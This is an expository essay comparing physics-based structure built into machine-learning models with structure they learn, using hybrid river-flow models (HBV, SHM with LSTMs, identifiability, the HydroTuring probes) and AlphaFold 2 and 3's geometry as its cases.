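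Hydrologists usually score flow predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean)

If the observed flows are 1, 2 and 6 and the predictions are 1, 3 and 5, the efficiency is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the mean observed flow scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

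In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained hybrids built on HBV for 671 catchments in the United States. They also checked evapotranspiration, which they compared with satellite-based estimates, and the share of river flow that comes from groundwater. The training loss included neither quantity.

| Model | River flow, median efficiency | Evapotranspiration, median correlation | Groundwater share, correlation across catchments |
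|---|---|---|---|
| HBV, constant parameters | 0.628 | 0.788 | 0.621 |
| Modified HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
| Modified HBV, two daily parameters | 0.715 | 0.848 | 0.745 |
| LSTM alone | 0.72 | – | – |

With two daily parameters, the hybrid nearly matched the LSTM, and its evapotranspiration estimates also improved. The evapotranspiration check is more convincing than the one on the groundwater share, although the satellite product it relies on is itself a model's estimate. The reference values for the groundwater share come from river-flow records, and Feng and colleagues do not find the hybrid's agreement with them surprising.

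The network lowered β, one of the daily parameters, over the winter, which increases runoff, and raised it again over the summer. Feng and colleagues suggest that this makes up for a process missing from HBV. In a real catchment, months of accumulated groundwater can make heavy runoff more likely. They also warn against letting many parameters vary, because the network is so flexible that the system "may revert to being an LSTM variant" whose physical quantities no longer mean much.

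### Replacing the buckets with nonsense

*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) tests this warning on 669 catchments in Great Britain. An LSTM set all eight parameters of SHM every day. A sigmoid kept each parameter within a range earlier studies had found plausible, because without these limits the network could not find parameters that gave a working model.

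They then trained two more hybrids in the same way. The first replaced SHM with a single bucket with only two parameters, a recession parameter and a factor that scales evapotranspiration. The second, named NonSense, had no fast-flow store and sent all the water through the other stores in the wrong order, from slow baseflow to interflow to the soil. The table gives median efficiencies for the test years, 1998 to 2008. The last column covers 60 catchments with little human influence that are large enough for daily data.

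| Physical part | Calibrated alone, constant parameters | With daily parameters from the LSTM | The same, 60 catchments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.88 |

When calibrated alone, the three structures rank as a hydrologist would expect. When the LSTM sets their parameters, the single bucket slightly outperforms the sound model, and even NonSense beats the calibrated SHM in 60% of the catchments. Choosing between theories of a catchment by the accuracy of such hybrids could therefore favor the wrong one, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against it.

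A single bucket can do so well because a daily recession parameter, k, gives the network almost direct control of the simulated flow. If the bucket holds 100 mm and the network can choose any k from 1 to 500 days, it can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm that day. Setting k to 20 today and 95 tomorrow produces flows of 5 mm and then 1 mm, provided no rain falls in between. In NonSense, training pushed the recession parameters of the first two stores to their lower limits, which removed as much of the unwanted delay as the ranges allowed. The parameters compensated for the model's structure, much as training compensated for the robot planner's incorrect model of its world.

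In the public review of the paper, a referee proposed an even simpler physical part, in which river flow equals rainfall times a daily coefficient from the network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this would very likely perform about as well but would explain nothing. Their estimate of its performance may be too generous, since it would predict zero flow on every day without rain. They also conceded that the single-bucket hybrid behaves as a variant of an LSTM.

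### What the soil store still means

A network that can override the buckets doesn't necessarily do so when the buckets are sound. To test this, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store of the SHM hybrid, which was trained without soil data, with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction that combines a land-surface model with past weather. The median correlation was 0.86. The hybrid's soil store also had a correlation of 0.96 with that of the ordinary, calibrated SHM. They conclude that the network operated the store consistently and that the hybrid recovered soil moisture without training on it.

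The other soil-moisture results make this conclusion weaker than it sounds.

| Model | Median correlation with ERA5-Land soil moisture |
|---|---|
| SHM, calibrated alone | 0.86 |
| SHM with LSTM | 0.86 |
| NonSense with LSTM | 0.85 |
| Single bucket with LSTM | 0.82 |
| LSTM alone, with a probe | 0.90 |

NonSense does almost as well as the sound model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute this to the weather data, since any store that fills with rain and empties by evapotranspiration will be wet in winter and dry in summer. The referee also objected that correlation is a weak measure for data with a yearly cycle. The researchers scaled both series to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the timing of wet and dry spells but not the amount of water. The results show that daily parameters did no visible harm to the soil store in SHM, but they can't show that its structure is right.

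The last row comes from an earlier study by Thomas Lees and colleagues, who trained a small extra model, or probe, to read soil moisture from the LSTM's memory. The probe was more accurate than the hybrid but, unlike the hybrid, it needs soil-moisture data for training.

The daily parameters show more clearly what the network is doing. They would stay constant in a perfect bucket model, so their movement indicates how much the network has to compensate. In one catchment, the soil capacity and β rose in dry periods, which held back water, and fell in wet ones. The baseflow parameter also followed the seasons, which is consistent with dry soil conducting water less well. In another catchment, where the network had raised the efficiency from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain four times as large as in the first, most parameters jumped from day to day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues infer that SHM suits the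 second catchment badly and that the network is making its own flow predictions and imposing them through the parameters, the only part of the model it controls.

A more detailed physical part would leave less for the network to correct. Feng and colleagues' hybrid ran 16 copies of HBV in parallel and could keep its recession parameters constant. But Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a large set of buckets with adjustable outflows starts to resemble an LSTM, whose memory cells also fill and empty.

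Training can make even the names of the stores inaccurate. Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, built models of 513 American catchments from small units that conserve water. They set up some units as snow stores and others as soil stores, then tuned all of them on river flow. They caution that the units may not keep these roles after tuning. For each catchment, they chose the best model from each of two families, one with prescribed pathways and one with a freer network layout. The two models had the same number of stores in about 75% of catchments but the same detailed structure in only 34%. River-flow data seem to provide some evidence of how many stores a catchment needs, but much less of what those stores are.

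### When the rain data are wrong

Conserving water made the SHM hybrid less accurate in some catchments. Its efficiency was below zero in 44 of the 669 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst catchments for SHM alone, which suggests errors in the weather data. If the rain gauges recorded 800 mm a year and the river carried 900 mm, no parameter values could supply the missing water. An LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn that the river carries more than the gauges imply.

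The guarantee is therefore only as useful as the measurements it depends on. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues concluded that their hybrid had no considerable advantage over an LSTM apart from its access to variables it was not trained on, which probes can also provide. A follow-up on floods, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but that in the most extreme ones the hybrids had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks.

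### Why the data cannot determine the physics

The underlying problem is one of identifiability, and it appears in the simplest possible hybrid:

y = ax + g(x)

In the model y = ax + g(x), a is a physical parameter and g is a network that can represent any function. If the true values are a = 2 and g(x) = x³, a model with a = 5 and g(x) = x³ − 3x gives exactly the same output for every x. Each value of a has a matching g, so no amount of data can determine a, even though two measurements would be enough if the formula were y = ax. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the network fits all the data by itself and the scientific part goes unused.

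The river hybrids also allow different internal values to produce the same output. A bucket holding 100 mm of water with k = 20 releases 5 mm, and so does one holding 50 mm with k = 10. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) gives an example from a global water and carbon model. Its training data include total evapotranspiration but not how much comes from plants, from soil and from rain caught on leaves. A total of 3 mm could be 2 + 0.7 + 0.3 or 1 + 1.5 + 0.5, and both splits fit the data equally well. The paper aims to make the range of splits that fit the observations explicit in the model's output.

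Very different parameter values can fit the same river equally well, even without a neural network in the model. Hydrologists have known this for decades and call it equifinality. In *Beware of Complexity Bias*, Janssen and Yang (2026) add that calibration can systematically favour the wrong values. Some of HBV's 15 parameters matter only part of the time. The snowmelt rate, for example, has no effect unless there is snow. Parameter values that keep the snow store active for longer give the model more ways to fit noise, so calibration tends to favour them. Janssen and Yang demonstrated the bias on synthetic data with known parameters and propose a penalty on this extra flexibility.

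### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss. For y = ax + g(x), the usual penalty is the average of g², so that the network fits only what the physics can't. This selects a single value of a, but not always the right one. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the example above, the penalty selects a = 2.6 instead of 2, because the curve x³ partly resembles a straight line and the penalty assigns that part to the physics. Regularization is therefore reliable only if the missing physics has little in common with the known physics. Models that are not simple sums also need a new penalty for each architecture.

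Takeishi instead looks for flat minima, where the model still works if the network's weights change a little. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The idea is that a wrong physical parameter requires a finely tuned network to cancel the error, whereas the right one leaves the network a simpler function to learn. The table compares the two remedies on a simulated pendulum with unknown friction and on wind tunnel measurements.

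| Error | No remedy | Penalty on the network's contribution | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, physical parameter | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| Pendulum, prediction | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Wind tunnel, physical parameter | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Wind tunnel, prediction | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

In the wind tunnel, the error in the parameter falls by a factor of more than 30 while the prediction error hardly changes, so a test of predictions would not have revealed the bad parameter. For the pendulum, the penalty gives the best parameter but makes the predictions almost five times worse. The penalty failed on another simulated system, an oscillator whose missing physics includes a cubic term, perhaps for the same reason as in the example with x³. Its parameter was off by 0.187, compared with 0.013 for flat minima. Takeishi stresses that flat minima don't guarantee the correct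 value either, and no method can without assumptions about how the data arose.

Meta-learning uses data from several related systems. Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, studied pendulums with a model that includes the effect of gravity but not the friction or the external force. For each recording, the model also receives a few others from the same pendulum, so its network has to describe what they share. They proved that, with enough different systems and under certain other conditions, this determines the network's hidden variables up to a linear transformation. The friction and the force involve three unknown numbers, and the model describes each number by a mean and a variance, so the theorem requires 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 pendulums. In their experiment, the match between the hidden variables and the true values rose above 0.85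 at seven pendulums and levelled off from eight.

An earlier hybrid, without meta-learning, reproduced the recordings slightly better than the new method, with an error of 0.027 compared with 0.029. But when the same pendulum started from a new position, the earlier hybrid's error was 1.74 and the new method's was 0.07. Ye and colleagues suggest using predictions from new starting positions to test identifiability when the true parameters are unknown. The new method requires knowing which recordings belong to the same system.

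Another proposal, *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026), treats the network's weights as ordinary model parameters. It checks whether the data determine the weights too, and uses the result to choose the network's size.

### Probing models for physical laws

Hydrologists already rely on the internal quantities these hybrids compute. In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, Ji, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a differentiable HBV model worldwide and tested it on 61 large rivers not used in training. For the 28 with little human influence, its average yearly runoff was off by 32 mm, compared with 62 and 75 mm for two established global models. They then used it to map where the share of river flow from groundwater has changed since 2001. River gauges do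 not measure this share, so the map depends on the model's internal water stores and not just on how accurately it predicts runoff.

In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a model can match a river record closely without conserving water. They fitted two simple models to the same synthetic record. One conserved water and reached an efficiency of 0.97. The other sent 15% of its water to a hidden sink and still reached 0.93, far above the 0.75 that a common guideline rates as very good.

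HydroTuring therefore tests a model's behaviour instead of its fit. Each of its 37 probes is a controlled experiment on one physical law: 24 test conservation of mass, 7 test energy and 6 test momentum. One probe warms the air by 3 °C and keeps the rain the same, and the model's runoff must fall. Another supplies the same weather in hourly and in daily steps, and the two resulting volumes of water must agree to within 10%. Before adding a probe, the team checks that physically exact models pass it and that deliberately broken ones fail. A model gets a score on a probe only if it outputs the quantities the probe needs.

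| Models | Probes passed | Probes scored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 exact reference models | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| 22 process-based models | 302 | 398 | 76% |
| 7 AI-based models, together | 98 | 133 | 74% |
| of these: differentiable HBV | 15 | 21 | 71% |
| of these: 5 versions of a mass-conserving network | 78 | 101 | 77% |
| of these: LSTM | 5 | 11 | 45% |

Six of the seven AI-based models contain explicit stores of water, and five of those six are the same network at different stages of training. The similar totals of 76% and 74% therefore do not show that a pure network is as physically consistent as a conventional model. The only pure network, an LSTM for flood forecasting, failed more than half of the probes it was scored on. After two years without rain, it still predicted a steady flow of 0.3 mm a day. It had no score on the other 26 probes, mostly because it does not output stores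 or evapotranspiration.

Conventional models did not do especially well either. Every model that reported a full water budget closed it to within 2.5% of precipitation over the ten-year test, but many responded wrongly to changed inputs or let a store exceed its capacity. In a probe that simulated withdrawing water for irrigation, 22 of the 27 scorable models failed to account for the withdrawal properly.

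The differentiable HBV model passed all three budget probes that applied to it and the probes on extreme rain and warming. It failed six others. Its runoff differed by 12.1% of precipitation between hourly and daily steps, probably because its parameters still assumed a daily step. When snow fell as rain instead, runoff changed by 35% of the rain, against a limit of 5%. Adding rain lowered the flow on some later days. The properties tested by these failed probes do not follow from the water balance, so nothing in the design protected them during training.

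The same division is sharper in the mass-conserving network. All five versions conserved water to within 0.001%, but the version from training round 27 failed two probes and the one from round 2,707 failed six. In the later version, enlarging a storm increased runoff by 1.17 times the added rain.

A model may fail a probe for reasons other than broken physics. The weather and catchments in HydroTuring are synthetic, so a trained model may be operating far outside its training data. The code that connects a model to the benchmark can also affect the results. In an early run of the differentiable HBV model, a different but reasonable value for one missing catchment attribute changed two verdicts. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest running the probes on versions saved during training and choosing among them by physical behaviour as well as accuracy.

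## AlphaFold's built-in geometry and its later removal

Chemists know the parts of a protein far better than hydrologists know the inside of a catchment. Bond lengths and angles hardly vary from one protein to the next, so a designer can build them into a model instead of leaving them to training. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind network that won the CASP14 blind test in 2020, has much of this geometry built in. AlphaFold 3, its 2024 successor, omits most of it and is more accurate.

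### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, and the shape it folds into determines what it does. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that there are too many possible shapes to try them all. If each residue can take three positions, a chain of 100 has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) describes five decades of attempts to model the physics of folding, none of which worked well enough on a large scale.

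Alignments of related proteins offer a shortcut, because mutations that occur together are evidence of contacts between residues, as in SMURF. Systems before AlphaFold 2 used this evidence to predict a table of distances between residues. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021) points out that these distances could contradict one another, and that a physics program then had to find a shape that came close to satisfying them. For example, predicted distances of 5, 4 and 12 Å between three residues can't all be right, because the longest can be at most 5 + 4 = 9 Å.

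AlphaFold 2 outputs atom positions directly, and a loss on those positions sends gradients back through the whole network. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å at CASP14, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

The first of the network's two main parts, the trunk, has 48 blocks that repeatedly update a representation of the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. Each block updates the entry for residues A and C using the entries for A–B and B–C, where B ranges over all the other residues. This layout makes it easy to learn that the distances among any three residues must form a triangle, but nothing forces the table to obey that rule. Mohammed AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*,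 writes that many groups, including his own, had tried to enforce the rule mathematically. He considers it a better general principle to determine only what information flows where, as AlphaFold 2 does.

### A gas of rigid residues

The second part, the structure module, turns the trunk's output into a shape. It treats the three main backbone atoms of each residue as a rigid triangle with its own coordinate system, or frame. A frame consists of a rotation R and a position t. A point with coordinates x in the frame lies at Rx + t in the protein. The triangle keeps its correct size and angles whatever the network's weights. For the side chains, the network predicts only torsion angles, which are rotations about bonds, and standard geometry then gives the atom positions.

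The module doesn't force neighboring triangles to stay connected. All the frames start at the same point with the same orientation, then move independently, which is why Jumper and colleagues call this representation a residue gas. If the module instead kept the chain intact and adjusted only its angles, rotating a single bond would move everything beyond it. A 1° rotation moves an atom 100 Å away by up to 1.7 Å. Correcting a loop mid-chain without moving the rest would take several coordinated rotations. Independent frames let the network correct every part of the protein at once, though they often break the chain in the process.

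The module applies the same update eight times. In each update, invariant point attention lets each residue collect information from the others, and then each residue moves and turns. AlphaFold also refines its prediction by recycling, which sends the predicted structure back to the start of the trunk for up to three more passes through the whole network.

### Why moving the protein leaves attention unchanged

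Attention decides how much each residue takes from every other. In invariant point attention, residue i places query points q around itself, and residue j places key points k. The attention score includes a negative multiple of the squared distance between them:

score = … − w × |(Rᵢq + tᵢ) − (Rⱼk + tⱼ)|²

where w is a trained positive number. The score is highest when j's key point lies exactly where i placed its query point.

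Now rotate the whole protein by Q and shift it by c. Every frame's rotation becomes QR and its position becomes Qt + c, so the difference inside the bars becomes

(QRᵢq + Qtᵢ + c) − (QRⱼk + Qtⱼ + c) = Q × [(Rᵢq + tᵢ) − (Rⱼk + tⱼ)]

The shift cancels, a rotation doesn't change a length, and the other terms in the score don't use coordinates, so the score stays the same. This holds for any trained values of q, k and w, so it is guaranteed by construction.

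The information each residue receives also includes points in space. The module converts these points into the receiving residue's own frame, where the rotation and the shift cancel again. Each residue then moves relative to its own frame, so rotating the protein rotates the update in the same way. Mathematicians call the scores invariant and the updates equivariant.

### What the loss has to supply

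The main loss, the frame-aligned point error, computes every atom's position relative to each residue's coordinate frame, in both the predicted and the true structure. It then measures the distance between the two positions, caps large values and averages the results. The orientation of the whole prediction doesn't affect this error.

The loss can also distinguish a protein from its mirror image, which a table of distances cannot do. Reflecting a protein in the plane of one residue's backbone triangle preserves all distances between atoms and leaves that residue's frame unchanged, but it moves an atom 3 Å above the plane to 3 Å below it. The atom's position relative to that frame is then off by 6 Å. Jumper and colleagues describe the loss as AlphaFold's main source of chirality, or handedness.

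The network has no such exact guarantee that the chain is unbroken. In the second stage of training, an additional loss penalizes broken links and other violations, such as overlapping atoms, but some remain. A conventional physics program then moves the atoms of the network's output by gradient descent on an energy formula, and only this step enforces the geometry of the links exactly. It doesn't improve the usual accuracy scores, whereas the bundle adjustment that follows VGGT in 3D vision made the camera estimates much more accurate.

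### What happened when parts were missing

Jumper and colleagues measured how much each component contributes by retraining the network without it. They tested these versions on the 87 CASP14 protein domains and on 2,261 other protein chains. The version without invariant point attention calculates coordinates directly from the trunk's representation of the sequence, in whatever orientation it has learned to use. Its accuracy was nearly unchanged, which shocked AlQuraishi. The loss probably helps explain this result, because it accepts any orientation and so lets the network settle on one.

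Removing both invariant point attention and recycling reduced accuracy considerably, so each seems able to do much of the refinement that the other normally does. AlQuraishi interprets the results to mean that removing recycling alone also does little harm, but Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". AlQuraishi also defends the geometric module as more efficient than recycling. Its eight layers share weights, while recycling runs a trunk of 48 blocks up to four times.

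Another version tested joint training by stopping the gradients of the structure loss before they reached the trunk, which then learned only from side tasks such as predicting distances and hidden amino acids. This lowered accuracy more than removing invariant point attention did, so training the trunk for the final structure mattered more than making the last module symmetric.

The evolutionary data also mattered. Jumper and colleagues reran the finished network without two of its large sequence databases and measured its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100.

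| Databases removed | Average loss of accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| Both | 6.1 |

Scores for most proteins hardly changed in these tests, but a few fell by more than 20 points. AlQuraishi notes that the version without invariant point attention and recycling did much worse on proteins with few known relatives.

Jumper and colleagues found that either kind of triangle operation, triangle attention or a simpler multiplication, was enough for accurate structures, although using both was better. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) reports that skipping triangle attention in OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, had minimal effect on predictions for most proteins. The most critical form of attention was the one that compares different sequences at the same position in the alignment.

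*Match and Correct* (2026) reports that the distances in the pair table become more accurate and more consistent in stages as the table passes through the trunk. One of the most important components for this is the pair transition, a small ordinary network that processes each entry in the table separately and contains no geometry. Skipping it in the first 20 blocks instead of the first 10 lowered the accuracy of the final structure by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this is a harsher test than retraining the model without the component, because the later blocks were trained to use its output.

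Jumper and colleagues also examined the trunk's intermediate results by freezing it and training a separate structure module to predict the protein's structure from the output of each of its 48 blocks. The method is similar to using a probe to estimate soil moisture from an LSTM's internal state. Four passes through the trunk gave 192 structures, which improved steadily after the first few blocks. The network found the final structure of one protein within the first few blocks, but for a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure almost until the end.

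### Atoms without frames

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, including many drugs. Frames and torsion angles suit proteins because all amino acids share the same backbone, but arbitrary molecules have no common backbone and would need many special rules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues therefore replaced the structure module with one that works on raw atom coordinates (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024).

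The AlphaFold 3 paper gives two further reasons for removing the built-in geometry. Removing most of the structure module's complexity from AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only modestly, and the penalties for chemically implausible structures had needed careful tuning.

The new module uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the atom positions in a known structure, and the network learns to predict the original positions. Removing a little noise teaches the network bond lengths and angles, while removing a lot teaches it the overall arrangement of the atoms. To make a prediction, the program starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. The program also rotates and shifts each training example at random, so the network has to learn from data that orientation doesn't matter.

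Diffusion also removes a reason for building in bond lengths. Suppose an atom is bonded to a neighbour 1.5 Å away and is equally likely to lie to its left or its right. A network that minimizes the squared error will predict the average of the two positions, which is on top of the neighbour. A diffusion model instead samples one of the two positions, and the bond has the right length either way. Abramson and colleagues argue that this makes torsion angles and violation penalties unnecessary, since each sample has sharp local structure even when it is uncertain which sample is right.

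The model learned local geometry quickly. Accuracy within single chains reached 97% of its maximum in the first 20,000 training steps, while accuracy on contacts between proteins took 60,000 steps to reach that level.

On 428 protein–ligand structures, AlphaFold 3 placed far more ligands within 2 Å of their true position than Vina, a conventional docking program, even though only Vina received information from the solved structure of the protein and ligand together. AlphaFold 3 was also more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and protein–protein contacts. On RNA, it outperformed the best fully automatic competitor but not a team that had input from human experts.

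These gains show that a system can reach higher accuracy without frames, but they don't show that removing the frames improved accuracy, because AlphaFold 3 also had a new trunk, more kinds of training data and a different training schedule. AlphaFold 3 kept some of the built-in structure, since its trunk still has 48 blocks that process pairs of residues in largely the same way as before.

### Wrong hands and overlapping chains

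The new design produces errors that AlphaFold 2's geometry had mostly ruled out. On the protein–ligand benchmark, 4.4% of the predictions had the wrong chirality, even though the network receives a reference structure with the correct chirality for each molecule. In one case, the network turned a sugar acid into a different form by placing a group on the wrong side of a single atom, a kind of change that may stop a drug from working.

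Atoms also sometimes overlap. In extreme cases, AlphaFold 3 has placed entire copies of a protein on top of each other.

The program deals with these errors mainly by selection. It normally generates 25 structures and ranks them by estimated accuracy, and on the ligand benchmark it divided the score by 100 if a ligand had the wrong chirality or overlapped the protein. The 4.4% figure was measured after this selection. Ranking can't repair a structure, so it fails when all the samples are wrong. Most of the remaining overlaps occur in very large complexes of proteins and nucleic acids.

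A third problem is that diffusion models tend to produce plausible but false compact structures for regions that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually predicted these regions as long loose ribbons, which a biologist could recognize at a glance. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar ribbons. AlphaFold 3 usually assigns very low confidence to the false structures that remain.

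| Property | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of each backbone triangle | Exact by construction | Learned |
| Side-chain bond lengths and angles | Exact by construction | Learned |
| Same treatment in every orientation | Exact in the structure module | Learned from random rotations |
| Unbroken chain | Penalty in training, then physical relaxation | Learned |
| No overlapping atoms | Penalty in training, then physical relaxation | Learned, then selection among samples |
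| Correct handedness | Mainly from the frame-aligned error | Learned, then selection among samples |

### Steering and projection

Researchers have since tried to restore physical rules without restoring the frames. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) examines physical errors in Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, two later models of the same type as AlphaFold 3. The diffusion loss of AlphaFold 3 and related models contains no penalty for such errors, apart from a term for the bonds of attached ligands and sugars.

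The Boltz models can use steering, which pushes the atoms towards valid positions as the program removes the noise. It covers seven families of constraints, including chirality and overlaps. In a simplified example, two atoms are 2 Å apart but should be at least 3 Å apart. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, each gradient step of size 0.1 removes a fifth of the shortfall, and after ten steps the atoms are 2.89 Å apart. Steering makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, particularly as the network may be moving the atoms in another direction.

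Projection moves the atoms to a nearby arrangement that satisfies the constraints, here by pushing each atom 0.5 Å outwards. The optimization layers that return the closest valid portfolio work the same way, but molecular constraints are harder to satisfy because many of them conflict or allow several separate solutions. A method called GSP builds a differentiable projection into Boltz and guarantees validity for the same seven families. It needs only two sampling steps, but the reduction in steps lowers its accuracy somewhat, and it required retraining the whole model. The 2026 paper instead applies projection when an already trained model runs.

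Both methods let the network learn general chemistry and add the rules where an engineer can inspect them. A prediction can still be wrong under either method, because a ligand with perfect bond lengths and no overlaps may be in the wrong pocket.

### Tests of binding physics

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether co-folding models, which predict a protein and its ligand together, place the ligand based on the forces that hold it there. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, and replaced the residues around the binding pocket with glycine, which has no real side chain. This should remove most of the attraction, but AlphaFold 3 and three other models still put ATP in the same place. When the researchers filled the pocket with bulky residues instead, the models' predictions still strongly favoured that site.

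The models may have reproduced a memorized ligand position for a familiar enzyme. But the test is somewhat unfair, because a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere and can't indicate that it no longer binds. The expected results also come from chemical reasoning rather than experiments on the altered enzymes. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found separate evidence for memorization, showing that accuracy falls as protein–ligand pairs become less similar to those in the training data.

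Abramson and colleagues report a related failure. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when it binds certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. A 2026 benchmark cited in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) found more generally that correct ligand placement and correct protein shape do not reliably occur together. A model that had learned why the drug closes the protein should get both right.

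Confidence scores help identify poor predictions, but they can be misleading, as when scrambled alignments raised AlphaFold 2's confidence. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) tests whether agreement among repeated samples indicates accuracy in seven co-folding models. It does, but a model can still produce the same wrong answer every time.

AlphaFold 2's geometry fixed the shape of each residue and made orientation irrelevant, but it contained no rule about which molecules attract each other, so none of these failures is a simple argument for bringing back the frames.

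### Learned and built-in symmetry

*SimpleFold* (2025) removes more of the built-in geometry than AlphaFold 3 did. This protein model from Apple uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, with no pair table or triangle operations. It learns to move atoms from random positions to a folded structure, with one additional loss term for local distances. Accuracy improved with scale, and the largest version, which has 3 billion parameters, is competitive on standard tests. *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on an Oxford protein informatics blog, describes it as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster.

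A similar change happened in 3D vision, where a large transformer with little built-in geometry overtook a differentiable version of the classical pipeline. The case for the change is partly practical, because standard transformer blocks run very efficiently on current hardware and engineers can fine-tune them with the same tools they use for language models.

It's also possible to see how an ordinary transformer could measure distance. Its attention score is a dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists. For points x and y in space, take the lists

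(2x₁, 2x₂, 2x₃, −|x|², −1) and (y₁, y₂, y₃, 1, |y|²)

For points x and y in 3D, the five-number vectors (2x, −|x|², −1) and (y, 1, |y|²) have the dot product 2x·y − |x|² − |y|², which equals −|x − y|². Five numbers are therefore enough for a score that depends only on distance, as in invariant point attention. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) found that transformers needed just five numbers to learn a good approximation. Most of the remaining error matched how much the predictions for a structure differed across random orientations, so the network was still learning the symmetry.

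But nothing supplies the squares in these lists, so the network has to learn to compute them. The Oxford blog describes how applying the usual encoding of word order to the three coordinates makes attention depend on direction as well as distance. The attention score is then roughly a sum of three cosines, one for the difference in each coordinate. For two points 0.5 units apart, the sum is 2.878 along an axis and 2.876 along a diagonal. At a distance of 3 units, it is 1.01 along the axis and −0.48 along the diagonal. After exponentiation, the point along the axis gets more than four times as much weight as the one along the diagonal, although both are equally far away.

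Some direct comparisons favour built-in symmetry. Prompted by AlphaFold 3, *Improving Molecular Modeling with Geometric GNNs* (2024) tested whether a deeper network could learn the symmetry when predicting the energies of molecules on catalyst surfaces. Networks with up to 26 interaction layers still performed worse than those that first turned each input to a standard orientation. The paper tested only one type of network and says that larger datasets might change the result.

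*Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) compared versions of a model that predicts how far each residue moves, and in which directions.

| Measure | Symmetry built in | Symmetry not built in |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the pattern of movement, including direction | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Correlation with the true amount of movement | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with the true joint movements of residues | 0.80 | 0.71 |

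The symmetry helped most in predicting the direction of movement, which changes when the protein rotates, and hardly at all in predicting the amount, which stays the same. The full model also outperformed other flexibility predictors with a fraction of the training data. Needing less data is the usual argument for building in a symmetry, because a network that has it doesn't need examples in every orientation. This advantage matters less for ordinary structure prediction, where the Protein Data Bank and millions of predicted structures are available, than for quantities that are hard to measure or simulate.

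Invariant point attention is therefore still widely used, especially in models that design new proteins and RNA. Its memory use grows with the square of the chain's length, which had limited it to fairly short chains. *Flash Invariant Point Attention* (2025) rewrites it to run on standard fast attention software, so that memory use grows only in proportion to length. The paper also reports slightly better results than the original.

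The Oxford blog guesses that the answer depends on resolution. Transformers can probably learn which distant parts of a protein touch, but fine detail may still need specialized geometry. The blog also cites tests of ESMFold, an earlier protein model, in which removing the pair table did more harm than replacing the structure module with a trivial one. This agrees with the AlphaFold 2 results, where removing the symmetric module did less harm.

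Many recent large systems keep the pair table and drop the frames. *SeedFold* (2025) uses a version of triangle attention whose computation grows more slowly with the size of the molecule. This version was as accurate as the original on most tasks and more accurate on proteins bound to DNA or RNA. Removing the predicted structures from SeedFold's training data, however, immediately made its protein structures worse. AlphaFold 3 also trained on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which did have frames and torsion angles, so some of the geometry it learned from data had been built into that earlier network.
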